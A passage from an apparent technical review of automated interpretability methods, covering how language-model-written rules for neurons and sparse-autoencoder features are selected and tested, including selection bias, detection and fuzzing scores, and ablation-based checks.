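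LFD's preference for rules that don't restate the label would need rethinking too. For the class "sports news", a rule that means "is sports news" tells the reader nothing. A neuron's group has no name to begin with, so a rule that matches its membership exactly is the ideal result. A filter that rejected rules for matching the label too closely would throw away the best ones. (LFD has such a filter, but Wang and colleagues switched it off in their experiments.)

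### One attempt, many attempts or revision

The simplest approach is to ask the explainer once and accept its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes this as common practice for neurons and features. Experiments by Zhong and colleagues give some idea of how much worse the results are with this approach.

| Experiment | No selection | Selection | Selection and revision |
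|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, 2022: tasks with a description close to a human one | 7% | 31% | not tested |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2023: planted differences that GPT-4 recovered when given the goal | 8% | 27% | not tested |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2024: average F1 against the known rules for clusters | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

Selection helped a lot every time, although part of the first gain in the 2024 experiment came from the directions in embedding space. But selection can't help if every proposal is bad. In the 2022 experiment, training the explainer on 302 example rules raised the result from 31% to 61%, and a larger explainer raised it to 76%.

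Revision can produce rules that were missing from the first batch. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023), the explainer proposes several rules, the system picks the one that fits the most examples, and the explainer gets feedback on that rule before proposing more. GnnXemplar's loop and the tree of revisions for sparse-autoencoder features use the same idea.

HypoGeniC, a system described in the survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), instead keeps a collection of rules and writes new ones from the examples that the existing rules fail to explain. This should work well for a neuron that fires on both power cuts and meter readings. If the first rule covered only power cuts, the meter readings would collect among the unexplained examples and lead to a second rule, whereas revising a single rule might only broaden it until it covered every message about electricity.

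Revising only the best rule so far can also confine the search to one idea. *LINE* (2026) gives an example from an image network. After the explainer settled on weightlifting as the explanation for a neuron, it kept proposing variations such as "dumbbell" and "barbell", sometimes repeating itself, and neglected other things the neuron might respond to.

The evidence that revision improves explanations of features is weaker than it looks. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) compared a one-shot explanation of each feature with up to four revisions. A revision ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if a feature has four revisions and all five explanations are equally good, a revision will rank first 80% of the time by chance. If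 the revisions are nearly identical, that figure falls towards 50%. The reported win rates are roughly what chance alone could produce.

The individual examples are more convincing. One feature's one-shot explanation was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the text was in informal French, the feature's main trigger. Revision probably helps most in cases like this, where the first rule lacks an important condition.

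Many explanations don't improve with revision. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports an average of 2.9 rounds of revision per feature for 250 features. Its main score for input rules is the lower of two measures: how well the rule covers inputs that activate the feature, and how well it rejects inputs just outside the boundary. This score rose for 35% of the features, stayed the same for 64% and fell for one feature. A system that keeps its best-scoring version will rarely record a fall, so the small number of falls isn't strong evidence that revising a rule rarely makes it worse.

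### Why the winner needs a fresh test

When a rule is chosen as the best of many candidates, part of its score may be luck, as with PRISM's best-of-five scores. This effect grows with the number of candidates. If 50 useless rules each have a true accuracy of 0.5 and their scores on 60 examples vary independently, the best will score about 0.64 on average.

*Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far luck can go. For one rule, chosen before anyone draws the $n$ validation examples, the probability that measured and true accuracy differ by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that this happens to at least one of $m$ rules can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, which is called a *union bound*. Setting the sum to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

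$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2000}{120}} \approx 0.25$$

for 50 candidates and 60 examples. With 95% confidence, every measured accuracy is within 25 percentage points of the true one, so a winner that scores 0.90 might have a true accuracy of only 0.65. The bound allows for the worst case, and the typical error is smaller. Adding candidates makes surprisingly little difference to it, since 500 candidates would raise the gap only to 29 points. Adding examples helps more, but it would take about 1,520 to reduce the gap to 5 points.

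By the same formula, the scores of five versions of a signature tested on GnnXemplar's forty validation nodes could be off by 26 points. A signature might therefore pass the 95% mark on those nodes and do much worse on others, which may partly explain why the WikiCS rules missed so many test nodes.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in a related setting, where language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better. With 16 items for choosing between versions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate items. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. In their exploratory runs, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round really improved on the previous version, so there were many chances to keep a rewrite that scored better only by luck. Rules for a network's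 groups are chosen in much the same way, though they may behave differently.

The remedy is to choose the winning rule first and then score it on examples that weren't used to write or choose it. Because the rule wasn't chosen for doing well on these examples, its score on them will be right on average, though it can still be imprecise. With 60 fresh examples and a single rule, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of about 18 points. Hu and Tang likewise found that 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gains but left single estimates off by about 6 points.

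*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the bias comes from the selection, whether or not the model learns anything. Choosing a rule therefore needs to be kept separate from testing it, even though the language model's parameters don't change when it proposes one.

Revising a rule in response to its test scores makes it easy to bias later scores by accident. *NeuronScope* (2026) scores each explanation of a neuron on held-out texts and gives the explainer all the earlier explanations and scores before the next attempt. Those texts then influence the final explanation even though the explainer never reads them, so an unbiased score requires a separate set of texts. The simple union bound doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that the candidates were fixed before scoring began.

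More examples also can't correct a biased judge. For the five findings detailed in the 2023 paper, the judge's estimates of $V$ ranged from 0.11 to 0.38, while human readers' estimates on separate texts ranged from 0.08 to 0.16. The human estimates are imprecise because each used fewer than 200 texts, but the judge's estimate was higher for all five findings. A search that keeps the rules the judge scores highest will also favour rules that the judge applies too loosely. When Zhong and colleagues trained a smaller explainer on the proposals that a language-model judge scored highest, the judge's estimate of $V$ rose from 0.22 to 0.37, but the human estimate rose only from 0.07 to 0.10.

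## How is a rule tested against the original model?

A rule should be tested on inputs that were not used to write or choose it. Researchers have compared rules with the model's final predictions, the texts that activate a unit, the individual words that activate it, the strength of each activation, and the model's response to texts written for the test. A rule can do well on one comparison and badly on another, and the disagreement often helps identify what is wrong with the rule.

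### Agreement with the model's predictions

The simplest test measures fidelity to the model's predictions. *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021) applies it to decision trees trained on a classifier's predictions instead of the true labels. A program can apply the resulting rules, so the test needs no judge. GnnXemplar's fidelity scores come from the same kind of comparison.

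A rule's accuracy on the true labels does not measure its fidelity to the network. Suppose the electricity company's network correctly sorts 90 of 100 messages into urgent and routine, and a rule gives the same answer as the network on 90 of the 100. The rule's accuracy could be anything from 80% to 100%. If it is 100%, the rule disagrees with the network on exactly the ten messages the network got wrong.

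A rule can also be right whenever it applies but apply to few inputs. Ramon and colleagues mention a study that predicted people's traits from the Facebook pages they liked, where "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Users liked 170 of the 55,814 pages on average, so a rule about one page applies to a small fraction of the users the model classes as highly intelligent. Rules built from broader groups of features imitated the models more closely.

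To test whether a rule fits the internal group that supplied its examples, researchers have to compare it with activations instead.

### Detection: does this text belong?

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues introduced several tests of this kind that need little compute in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint published in 2025 at the machine-learning conference ICML. Two of them, detection and fuzzing, are easiest to understand next to the older simulation test. Suppose a feature fires on words that report a power cut, and its rule is "words that report a power cut".

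| Test | What the judge gets with the rule | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | No power in our house since six this morning. | Whether the message contains what the rule describes |
| Fuzzing | **No power** in our house since six this morning. | Whether the marked words are the right ones |
| Simulation | No / power / in / our / house / since / six / this / morning | A predicted activation for each word |

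In detection, the judge reads five shuffled excerpts at a time and answers one or zero for each. The score is the share of correct answers. To compare ways of writing rules, Paulo and colleagues used 100 excerpts that activated each feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that didn't. The median score was about 0.74 in their main setup, compared with 0.51 for random explanations and 0.54 for explanations of an autoencoder with random weights.

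Including weak activations in the test changes which rules score well. For one feature, an explainer that was shown only the strongest examples wrote a rule about buffers, things that separate or protect, which had a detection score of 0.74. An explainer that was shown examples from the whole range added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and its rule scored 0.93. A test on the strongest activations alone would not have revealed this difference. But showing the explainer a wider range of examples doesn't always help. For a feature about food and leftovers, it led to a vague rule about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the strongest examples led to a rule about food that scored 0.89.

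Detection doesn't test which word activates the feature. It also fails to catch overly broad rules, such as "fires on the word *stop*", when the negative examples are chosen at random. Paulo and colleagues suggest using examples that activate features with similar directions as negatives, which Delisle and Tan later did.

### Fuzzing: are the marked words the right ones?

In fuzzing, some words in each excerpt are between markers, and the judge has to say whether every marked word fits the rule. The marked words activated the feature in some excerpts but not in others. The score is again the share of correct answers.

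Fuzzing can give a high score to a rule that names the right words but not the circumstances in which they matter. One feature in Gemma 2 9B fired mostly on phrases such as "is needed" and "is". Its rule described verbs that link a subject to additional information. The rule scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge could easily confirm that a marked "is" fitted. On detection, where no words are marked, it scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Nearly every English sentence has a verb that could fit the rule, and the judge rejected sentences that activated the feature and accepted others that didn't, such as one in which a neuroscientist "calls" some research a tour de force.

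### Simulation: how strong is the activation?

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation for neurons in 2023. The judge predicts an activation $s_t$ for each token $t$, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})(a_t-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}}$$

where the bars indicate averages. A rule has to be quite specific to score well. For a feature that fires on parts of web addresses, the rule "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The judge could recognise a web address but couldn't predict which parts of it would activate the feature.

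Correlation also misses some errors. Halving every prediction leaves the score unchanged, and large activations count for much more than small ones. If the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, a judge that predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 scores 0.97 despite missing one of the two active tokens. A rule can therefore omit a second, weaker meaning, such as the meter readings that activated the electricity company's neuron, and score almost as well.

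Paulo and colleagues also object that simulation usually covers only texts that activate the unit, although nearly all text doesn't. They argue that a rule should simply separate active from inactive texts, because a yes-or-no prediction captures most of the variation in a sparse feature anyway. How much it captures depends on the feature. Suppose a feature is active on a share $\pi$ of tokens, and when active has average $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its total variance is

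$$\pi\sigma^2 + \pi(1-\pi)m^2$$

and a perfect yes-or-no prediction accounts for the second term. For a rare feature with $\sigma = m/2$, that is 80% of the variance. With $\sigma = m$ it is only half, so for some features the strength of the activation does contain a lot that a plain rule leaves out.

### Choosing between these tests

Cost is the main practical reason to prefer detection and fuzzing. These were the estimates for scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each, at the prices of the time:

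| Test | Tokens read per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The form of simulation that takes less compute requires the probabilities that the judge assigns to words in its own prompt, and companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide them.

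Fuzzing and simulation ranked 800 rules similarly, with a correlation of 0.75. Detection and simulation agreed much less, at 0.44. People also rated how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 excerpts. Fuzzing matched their ratings best, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. But raters were to give the top rating to an explanation that "describes the activation of the tokens", which is close to what fuzzing measures, so this comparison may favour fuzzing.

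An even cheaper test uses no judge and ranks excerpts by the similarity of their embeddings to the rule's embedding. It would cost about $50 for 100,000 features, but its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.32. Paulo and colleagues recommend it for quickly finding explanations that need more work.

All of these tests concern the inputs that activate a feature. A feature that scores low on them may still have an easily described effect on the output, but finding that effect requires intervening on the feature.

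### New inputs written for the test

A language model can also write new texts that fit the rule, as in PRISM, and researchers can then measure whether the target model's unit responds. This test exposes a rule that is too broad, provided that the language model writes more than the most typical examples, but it can't expose one that is too narrow. For example, every new sentence about a Wednesday could activate the "days of the week" neuron in GPT-2 XL without revealing that the neuron also fires on Philadelphia.

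A poor result is also ambiguous, because either the rule misdescribes the positive examples or the feature doesn't fire reliably on inputs like them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these possibilities by leaving out the rule. They give GPT-4.1-mini fifteen excerpts that activate a feature, ask for ten new texts with the same properties, and run the new texts through the target model. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of these texts that activate it. A rule that described the positives perfectly would have this same precision on such texts.

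The test covered 2,061 features from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most were sensitive, but many with excellent explanations were not. Of the 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 low scores may be due to chance, because each feature was tested on only ten texts. If every feature had an independent 80% chance of firing on each suitable text, about 44 of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or less, but almost none would score 0.2 or less, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23.

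The new texts might also have been poor imitations. To check, annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature with examples that had activated it. They also rated genuine activating examples and texts written for unrelated features, without knowing which were which. They called 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones, and only one failed text "unrelated". One of the annotators was an author, but hiding the source of each text reduces the risk of bias.

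Some features therefore activate on only some of the texts that share what their examples have in common, with no obvious pattern. A rule such as "mentions watermelon" might then fit every example that activates the feature but wrongly predict activation on many new texts. Rewriting the rule won't help unless the explainer can find what distinguishes the texts that do activate the feature. The problem was worse in larger autoencoders, with average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million.

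These averages are probably optimistic for features in general. Tian and colleagues dropped features with fewer than fifteen examples in two million tokens, as well as features that often stopped firing when the examples were shortened to about twenty tokens. Together, these two filters removed 79% of features for the largest autoencoders, mainly rare ones and ones that depend on long contexts.

In preliminary experiments, adding an automatic description to the prompt made the new texts *less* likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think the descriptions were sometimes too general. If so, the examples contained information that the descriptions left out.

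### The natural proportions

Most of these tests use similar numbers of insiders and outsiders, so they can hide low precision, as the electricity company's test did. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 inputs, of which 200 are in the group, and a rule accepts 180 of the 200 along with 490 outsiders. It gets 90% of the insiders and 95% of the outsiders right, so its balanced accuracy is 92.5%. But only 27% of the 670 inputs it accepts are in the group.

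A test with equal numbers can still provide the ingredients for a realistic estimate. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is in the group, and the rule accepts a share $r$ of insiders and $q$ of outsiders, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)q} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.27$$

$q$ has to be known very accurately when the group is rare. Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of texts, and its rule accepts 90% of those and 3% of outsiders. The rule has about a 5% chance of rejecting all of 100 random outsiders, yet its precision is only 0.03.

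Scoring measures need testing too, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposes a framework that includes sanity checks for them. One simple check is to damage a perfect rule and see whether its score falls. The table shows the results of this check on the same 10,000 inputs. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the correlation between the rule's predictions and group membership, with both written as ones and zeros.

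| Rule | Insiders accepted | Outsiders accepted | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 200 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accepts twice as many inputs as it should | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Accepts half as many as it should | 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Recall alone does not show that a rule is too broad, and precision alone does not show that it leaves out members of the group. Balanced accuracy falls by only 0.01 for the rule that is twice as broad as it should be, so selecting rules by this measure tends to favor broad ones. F1 and MCC fall substantially for both kinds of error.

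### Rules for letters, scored on a whole vocabulary

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, show the same effect with features from sparse autoencoders. They used 168,964 tokens from the vocabulary of Gemma 2 2B, all made up of English letters, and could therefore score a rule on every token they had set aside. Their procedure has four steps:

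1. They split the tokens at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Claude Haiku 5.5 gets thirty training tokens from inside a set, such as those that activate one feature, and thirty from outside it. The outsiders match the insiders in length, in frequency and in whether they are English words, so a rule can't succeed by picking up on these surface differences.
3. It writes a rule of at most twenty words, such as "starts with b", or answers "no clear pattern".
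4. In a separate query, the model gets only the rule and selects the held-out tokens that satisfy it.

The explainer could answer "no clear pattern", but it still wrote a rule for 79% of randomly chosen features. Only 26% of the sampled features had a rule that reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on held-out tokens.

The held-out samples contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group instead of the natural proportions, which Zhang and colleagues warn favours broad rules. They looked for the features that best covered the tokens starting with each letter. These features usually fired on other tokens too, such as "getBean" and "listBox" for the "b" feature. A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of 0.55 on the whole test vocabulary.

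The pattern held across letters. On a sample with equal numbers from each group, "contains the letter" scored 0.78 and the explainer's own rules scored 0.73, compared with 0.56 for "starts with the letter". On the whole vocabulary, every description tested scored between 0.55 and 0.65, and the apparent advantage of the broad rules largely disappeared. A vocabulary of single tokens is unusually convenient for testing because it can be listed in full. Nobody can list every possible sentence, so for longer texts researchers have to sample in natural proportions or correct for them, with far more inputs from outside the group than most tests include.

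Zhang and colleagues also tried a *round trip*. They collected the tokens a rule accepts, searched all the features for the one that covers them, and checked whether it was the feature the rule described. Only 46% of the rules written for features led back to the same feature. In one failure, two features fired together on a set of tokens, which the explainer had described as farming terms. The search for farming terms found a feature that fires on everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

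The outcome depends on how the search picks a feature. With the letter features, 26% of rules returned when the search picked the smallest feature that covered at least 70% of the accepted tokens, and 66% returned when it picked the feature with the highest F1.

### Planted behaviours, where the right rule is known

Agreement scores also don't show whether a rule names the right property or one that happens to accompany it. To find out, researchers need a model whose correct rule they know because they built it in. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, planted behaviours in five language models by adding instructions that applied only to certain topics.

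Each topic had eleven scores from 1 to 5, for properties such as how common it is and how positively people write about it. One planted behaviour was to write several paragraphs about any topic that scored at most 2 for commonness and at least 3 for positivity. Rule-extraction methods then had to recover the condition from the topics' scores and measurements of the answers, such as length. Sovrano tested fourteen combinations of a condition and an affected measurement. His own method, RuleSHAP, first estimates how much each property matters and then searches for rules, favouring the important properties.

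RuleSHAP's top-ranked rule matched the planted condition exactly in 57% of cases, compared with 31% for RuleFit, an established method. But when Sovrano compared the topics each top-ranked rule selected with those that met the planted condition, the median MCC, a measure of agreement, was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. A rule with a different condition can select nearly the same topics, especially if the properties tend to occur together.

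Exact recovery is a strict standard because an equivalent rule in a different form does not count. RuleSHAP's top rule was exactly right in 67% of cases for conditions on one property and 72% for combinations of conditions, but only 40% for behaviours that included a disconnected condition, such as a score of 1, 3 or 5 but not 2 or 4.

These rules are numerical thresholds found by an algorithm, and they describe a model's behaviour rather than an internal group. The closest equivalent for rules in ordinary language is the work of Zhong and colleagues, who planted differences between sets of texts. In both cases, success on planted rules is best treated as a minimum requirement, because a planted condition has a short, exact statement by design and a group that forms during training may not.

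### When the judge makes the mistakes

Errors by the judge can also lower the score. Suppose the rule in the example with 10,000 inputs was perfect, but the judge wrongly rejected 10% of the inputs that fitted it and wrongly accepted 5% of those that didn't. The judge would then have accepted 180 insiders and 490 outsiders, as in the example, and the measured precision would be 27% even though the rule had no errors.

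The effect on balanced accuracy is easy to calculate if the judge's errors don't depend on group membership. Let $R$ and $Q$ be the shares of insiders and outsiders that the rule truly fits. Suppose the judge says yes to a share $s$ of the inputs that fit and $f$ of those that don't. It then accepts $sR + f(1-R)$ of the insiders and $sQ + f(1-Q)$ of the outsiders. The difference between these shares is $(s-f)(R-Q)$, and therefore

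$$\text{measured} - 0.5 = (s-f)\,(\text{true} - 0.5)$$

where both terms refer to balanced accuracy. With $s = 0.90$ and $f = 0.05$, a perfect rule scores 0.925 and a measured score of 0.80 corresponds to a true one of about 0.85. Researchers could estimate $s$ and $f$ by having people apply the rule carefully to a sample of inputs.

The judge's errors are worse when they correlate with membership in the group, because they can then raise the score. The formula also no longer applies in that case. For example, a neuron might fire on power cuts and meter readings while its rule mentions only power cuts. If the judge wrongly accepts meter readings too, the rule will look more complete than it is.

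The choice of judge affects the scores. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B. Detection and fuzzing scores were similar with either model, which is another advantage of these methods, but smaller judges gave lower scores on them too. Tian and colleagues inspected features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores and concluded that the low scores mostly reflected noise in the automatic evaluation.

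Unclear rules make the judge's task harder. The detection prompt in Paulo and colleagues' paper includes a sample rule about words for American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The prompt's sample answer accepts an excerpt about tackles and a guard but rejects one about a defensive end, although none of these players is a tight end. In the corresponding fuzzing example, a marked "end" in "Defensive end" counts as correct.

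Asking a language model whether a rule sounds right is not a reliable substitute for testing it. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge whether descriptions of the tokens shared by two features captured what the features had in common. It approved 38% of the descriptions that did well on held-out tokens and 37% of the others, so its approval predicted almost nothing about how well a description would do on those tokens.

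Executable rules such as GnnXemplar's avoid the judge's errors, which is a strong reason to write rules as code where the subject allows it. But errors can still enter before the rule is applied. For example, Sovrano's rules are exact thresholds on scores such as a topic's positivity, and those scores came from the language model under study. If the model scores a topic wrongly or inconsistently, the program's result can be wrong even though it applies the rule correctly.

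## Does the rule name what drives the model's behaviour?

A rule that agrees with the model on held-out inputs predicts which inputs are in the group. Readers usually also believe that the property named in the rule makes the model respond as it does. Agreement tests don't support this belief, because two properties that nearly always occur together predict group membership about equally well, even if the model responds to only one of them.

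Suppose that the electricity company's customers mostly report power cuts from their phones, since their computers are off, and that the phones add a line to the end of each message. A neuron fires on nearly all of these messages and few others, so the rule *the writer reports a power cut* has high precision and recall. If the neuron is responding to the added line instead, editing the messages will reveal this, but collecting more messages from the same customers won't.

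| Message | Neuron |
|---|---|
| No power in our house since six. *Sent from my phone* | fires |
| No power in our house since six. | stays at zero |
| Please resend my March bill. *Sent from my phone* | fires |
| Please resend my March bill. | stays at zero |

The neuron responds to the last line, and the power cut makes no difference. The rule would fail as soon as the phones stopped adding that line.

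Editing the input shows what activates the neuron, but not whether the neuron affects which messages the network marks urgent. To test that, researchers change the activation itself. In an *ablation*, they replace it with a neutral value, such as its average, and run the rest of the network as usual. If the network still marks the message urgent, the neuron wasn't necessary for that result. It may still contribute when intact, because other neurons may carry the same information and make up for its loss.

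### Masking words

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses edits to the input. Its main example is a classifier with about 66 million parameters that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. The rules come from thresholds, a decision tree and a list of keywords rather than from a language model.

The method first looks for neurons that separate one class from the rest. For a class $c$ and a neuron with activation $z(x)$, it searches for the threshold $t$ with the highest *purity*:

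$$\text{purity}(t) = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : z(x) \ge t\}|}{|X_c|} + \frac{|\{x \in X_{\neg c} : z(x) < t\}|}{|X_{\neg c}|}$$

where $X_c$ contains the inputs in the class and $X_{\neg c}$ all the others. A neuron that reaches its threshold on 90% of sad tweets and stays below it on 80% of the rest has a purity of 1.7. Purity is simply twice the balanced accuracy of the rule "the activation is at least $t$", so a useless neuron scores 1 and a perfect one scores 2. The average rose from 1.1 in the first layer to 1.8 in the last.

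For each class, Geng and colleagues keep the fifteen purest neurons and treat each as a condition that is true or false of a tweet. Each tweet in the class therefore has a pattern of fifteen true-or-false values. Joining the patterns with "or" produces a very long rule, which a decision tree shortens to clauses of about five conditions. The rules from the last layer classified 80.58% of tweets correctly, and the network classified 80.59% correctly. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity, because the rules and the network may make different mistakes.

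These rules refer to neurons by number, so they must be translated into words. The method takes a tweet that satisfies a clause, masks one word and runs the network again. If the clause becomes false, the method links the clause to that word and its position, for instance "sad" at the end of the tweet. In the first two layers, most of the words linked to the main sadness rule were words like "the", "of" and "I". In the last layer, they were "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare".

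Masking gives better evidence of cause than a list of words that are common in sad tweets, but its results can be misleading. If a tweet contains both "sad" and "depressed", masking either one alone may leave the clause true, so neither is counted as a cause. A word like "the" may be counted as a cause only because a neuron was barely above its threshold. Masking also doesn't test whether a word is enough to make the clause true, which could be tested by adding "sad" to a cheerful tweet. And because masking only measures the effect on the clause, it connects words to neurons without showing that those neurons determine the predicted emotion.

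### Swapping activations

Huang and colleagues tested that second connection in their 2023 paper, which also measured the precision and recall of explanations for GPT-2 XL neurons. They argued that a neuron can *encode* a concept, meaning it fires when the concept is present, even if the model doesn't *use* that neuron when working with the concept.

One way to test an explanation is to swap activations between two prompts. Suppose a neuron's explanation is "years". Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. Researchers run this prompt again, but set the neuron to the value it has when the prompt is "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron supplies the year, the answer should change to 2001. If the answer is still 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that affects this task. A swap is a stricter test than an ablation because the answer has to change to a particular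 value, not just change.

The tests covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, with tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. For each concept, neurons were ranked by how well their explanations had scored, and the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on were swapped together. On most tasks, swapping these neurons changed the answers about as often as swapping randomly chosen ones, though neurons with explanations about numbers did somewhat better than chance.

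The concepts were present in the neurons, however. When Huang and colleagues ranked neurons by how strongly their activations correlated with words for the concept, the effects were much larger, and the top 20% in the first layer accounted for 80% of the effect. Using the written explanations to choose which neurons to edit would therefore have worked about as well as choosing at random.

Swapping a single neuron never changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. This is evidence against treating an explanation of one neuron as an explanation of what the model does. It doesn't show that the neuron is irrelevant, because hundreds of neurons may produce the behaviour together.

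### Rules for when a neuron matters

In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) reverse the order. Their system, MechaRule, first finds neurons that affect the answer and then looks for a rule that predicts when they affect it. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a feed-forward layer outputs, not one of the intermediate values inside it. In the arithmetic experiments, three language models add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers up to 299.

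1. A language model compares problems that the target model got right with problems it got wrong, and proposes properties that might separate them, such as "first operand divisible by 3". A program must be able to check each property.
2. RuleSHAP, the method that Sovrano had tested on planted behaviours, combines the properties into rules for when the target model succeeds.
3. MechaRule uses these rules to choose two sets of problems, and searches for neurons whose ablation may change at least 20% of the answers in either set.
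4. For each of these neurons, RuleSHAP writes a new rule that predicts which answers the ablation changes.

The language model thus supplies the vocabulary but not the final rule. The rule also describes an unusual group, the problems on which the neuron matters, whether or not the neuron is especially active on them.

A search can cover tens of thousands of neurons, so MechaRule ablates them in groups. If ablating a group changes few answers, MechaRule drops that group. Otherwise, it splits the group in half and tests both halves. If one neuron in 1,024 matters, this takes 21 tests instead of 1,024. The method works only if the neuron's effect is still visible when the rest of its group is ablated too.

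Sovrano and colleagues checked this by ablating neurons one at a time in some of the runs. On problems the models had answered correctly, the group search found 456 of the 596 influential neurons, including all 89 whose ablation changed at least half of the answers. On problems the models had got wrong, where a neuron counts as influential only if ablating it corrects the answer, the search found only 24 of 207.

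They scored the final rules with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which the damaged-rule example used earlier. In terms of the four kinds of verdict, it is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

and ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 for a rule that is no better than chance. Suppose an ablation changes 100 of 1,000 answers, and a rule predicts 100 changes, of which 73 are right. Then TP is 73, FP and FN are 27 each, TN is 873, and the MCC is exactly 0.70. A rule at this level is useful but still misses about a quarter of the changes.

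Across all of the main experiments, including those outside arithmetic, 399 of 1,749 influential neurons got a rule with an MCC of at least 0.70 on held-out inputs. In arithmetic alone, it was 241 of 485:

| Target model | Influential neurons | With a rule at 0.70 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 135 | 114 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-J-6B | 310 | 115 |

The other 1,350 neurons also change the model's behaviour when ablated, but MechaRule has no short, accurate rule for when this happens. The list of properties may lack the right one, or a neuron may matter for several unrelated kinds of input. Some ablations may mainly change answers that the model only just got right, which may have nothing else in common.

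A neuron can also affect the answers to almost all problems. In Qwen2-7B, ablating one neuron in an early layer cut accuracy on previously solved problems to 3% in one test set and 0% in the other. The rule "every problem" would predict these changes almost perfectly, but it has no correlation with them because its prediction is the same for every problem. The paper also reports that every correct arithmetic answer changed under the ablation of at least one influential neuron. This headline result is less impressive given that a single neuron can account for nearly all of those changes.

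The figure of 114 for Qwen2-7B may be unreliable. Rules normally do better on the data used to choose them, but only 41 reached 0.70 when Sovrano and colleagues selected and scored the rules on all the problems. Perhaps the held-out problems included too few changed answers to score some of the rules reliably.

The rules from step 2 also contributed less than one would expect from the design. With rules learned from shuffled labels, the search led to 124 neurons with good final rules instead of 399, so misleading rules clearly hurt the search. But when MechaRule skipped the rules and divided the inputs by clustering their embeddings, the search still led to 342 such neurons.

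The choice of neutral value strongly affected how many neurons had a rule. MechaRule normally replaces an activation with its average at that position in the answer. When it instead used the closest value the model had produced, the number of neurons in Qwen2-7B with at least one rule fell from 135 to 50. An ablation can push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, so some of the lost answers may reflect general disruption. Even without such disruption, a lost answer shows only that the neuron is necessary for the answer under that replacement, not that it is sufficient.

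### Describing a feature by its output

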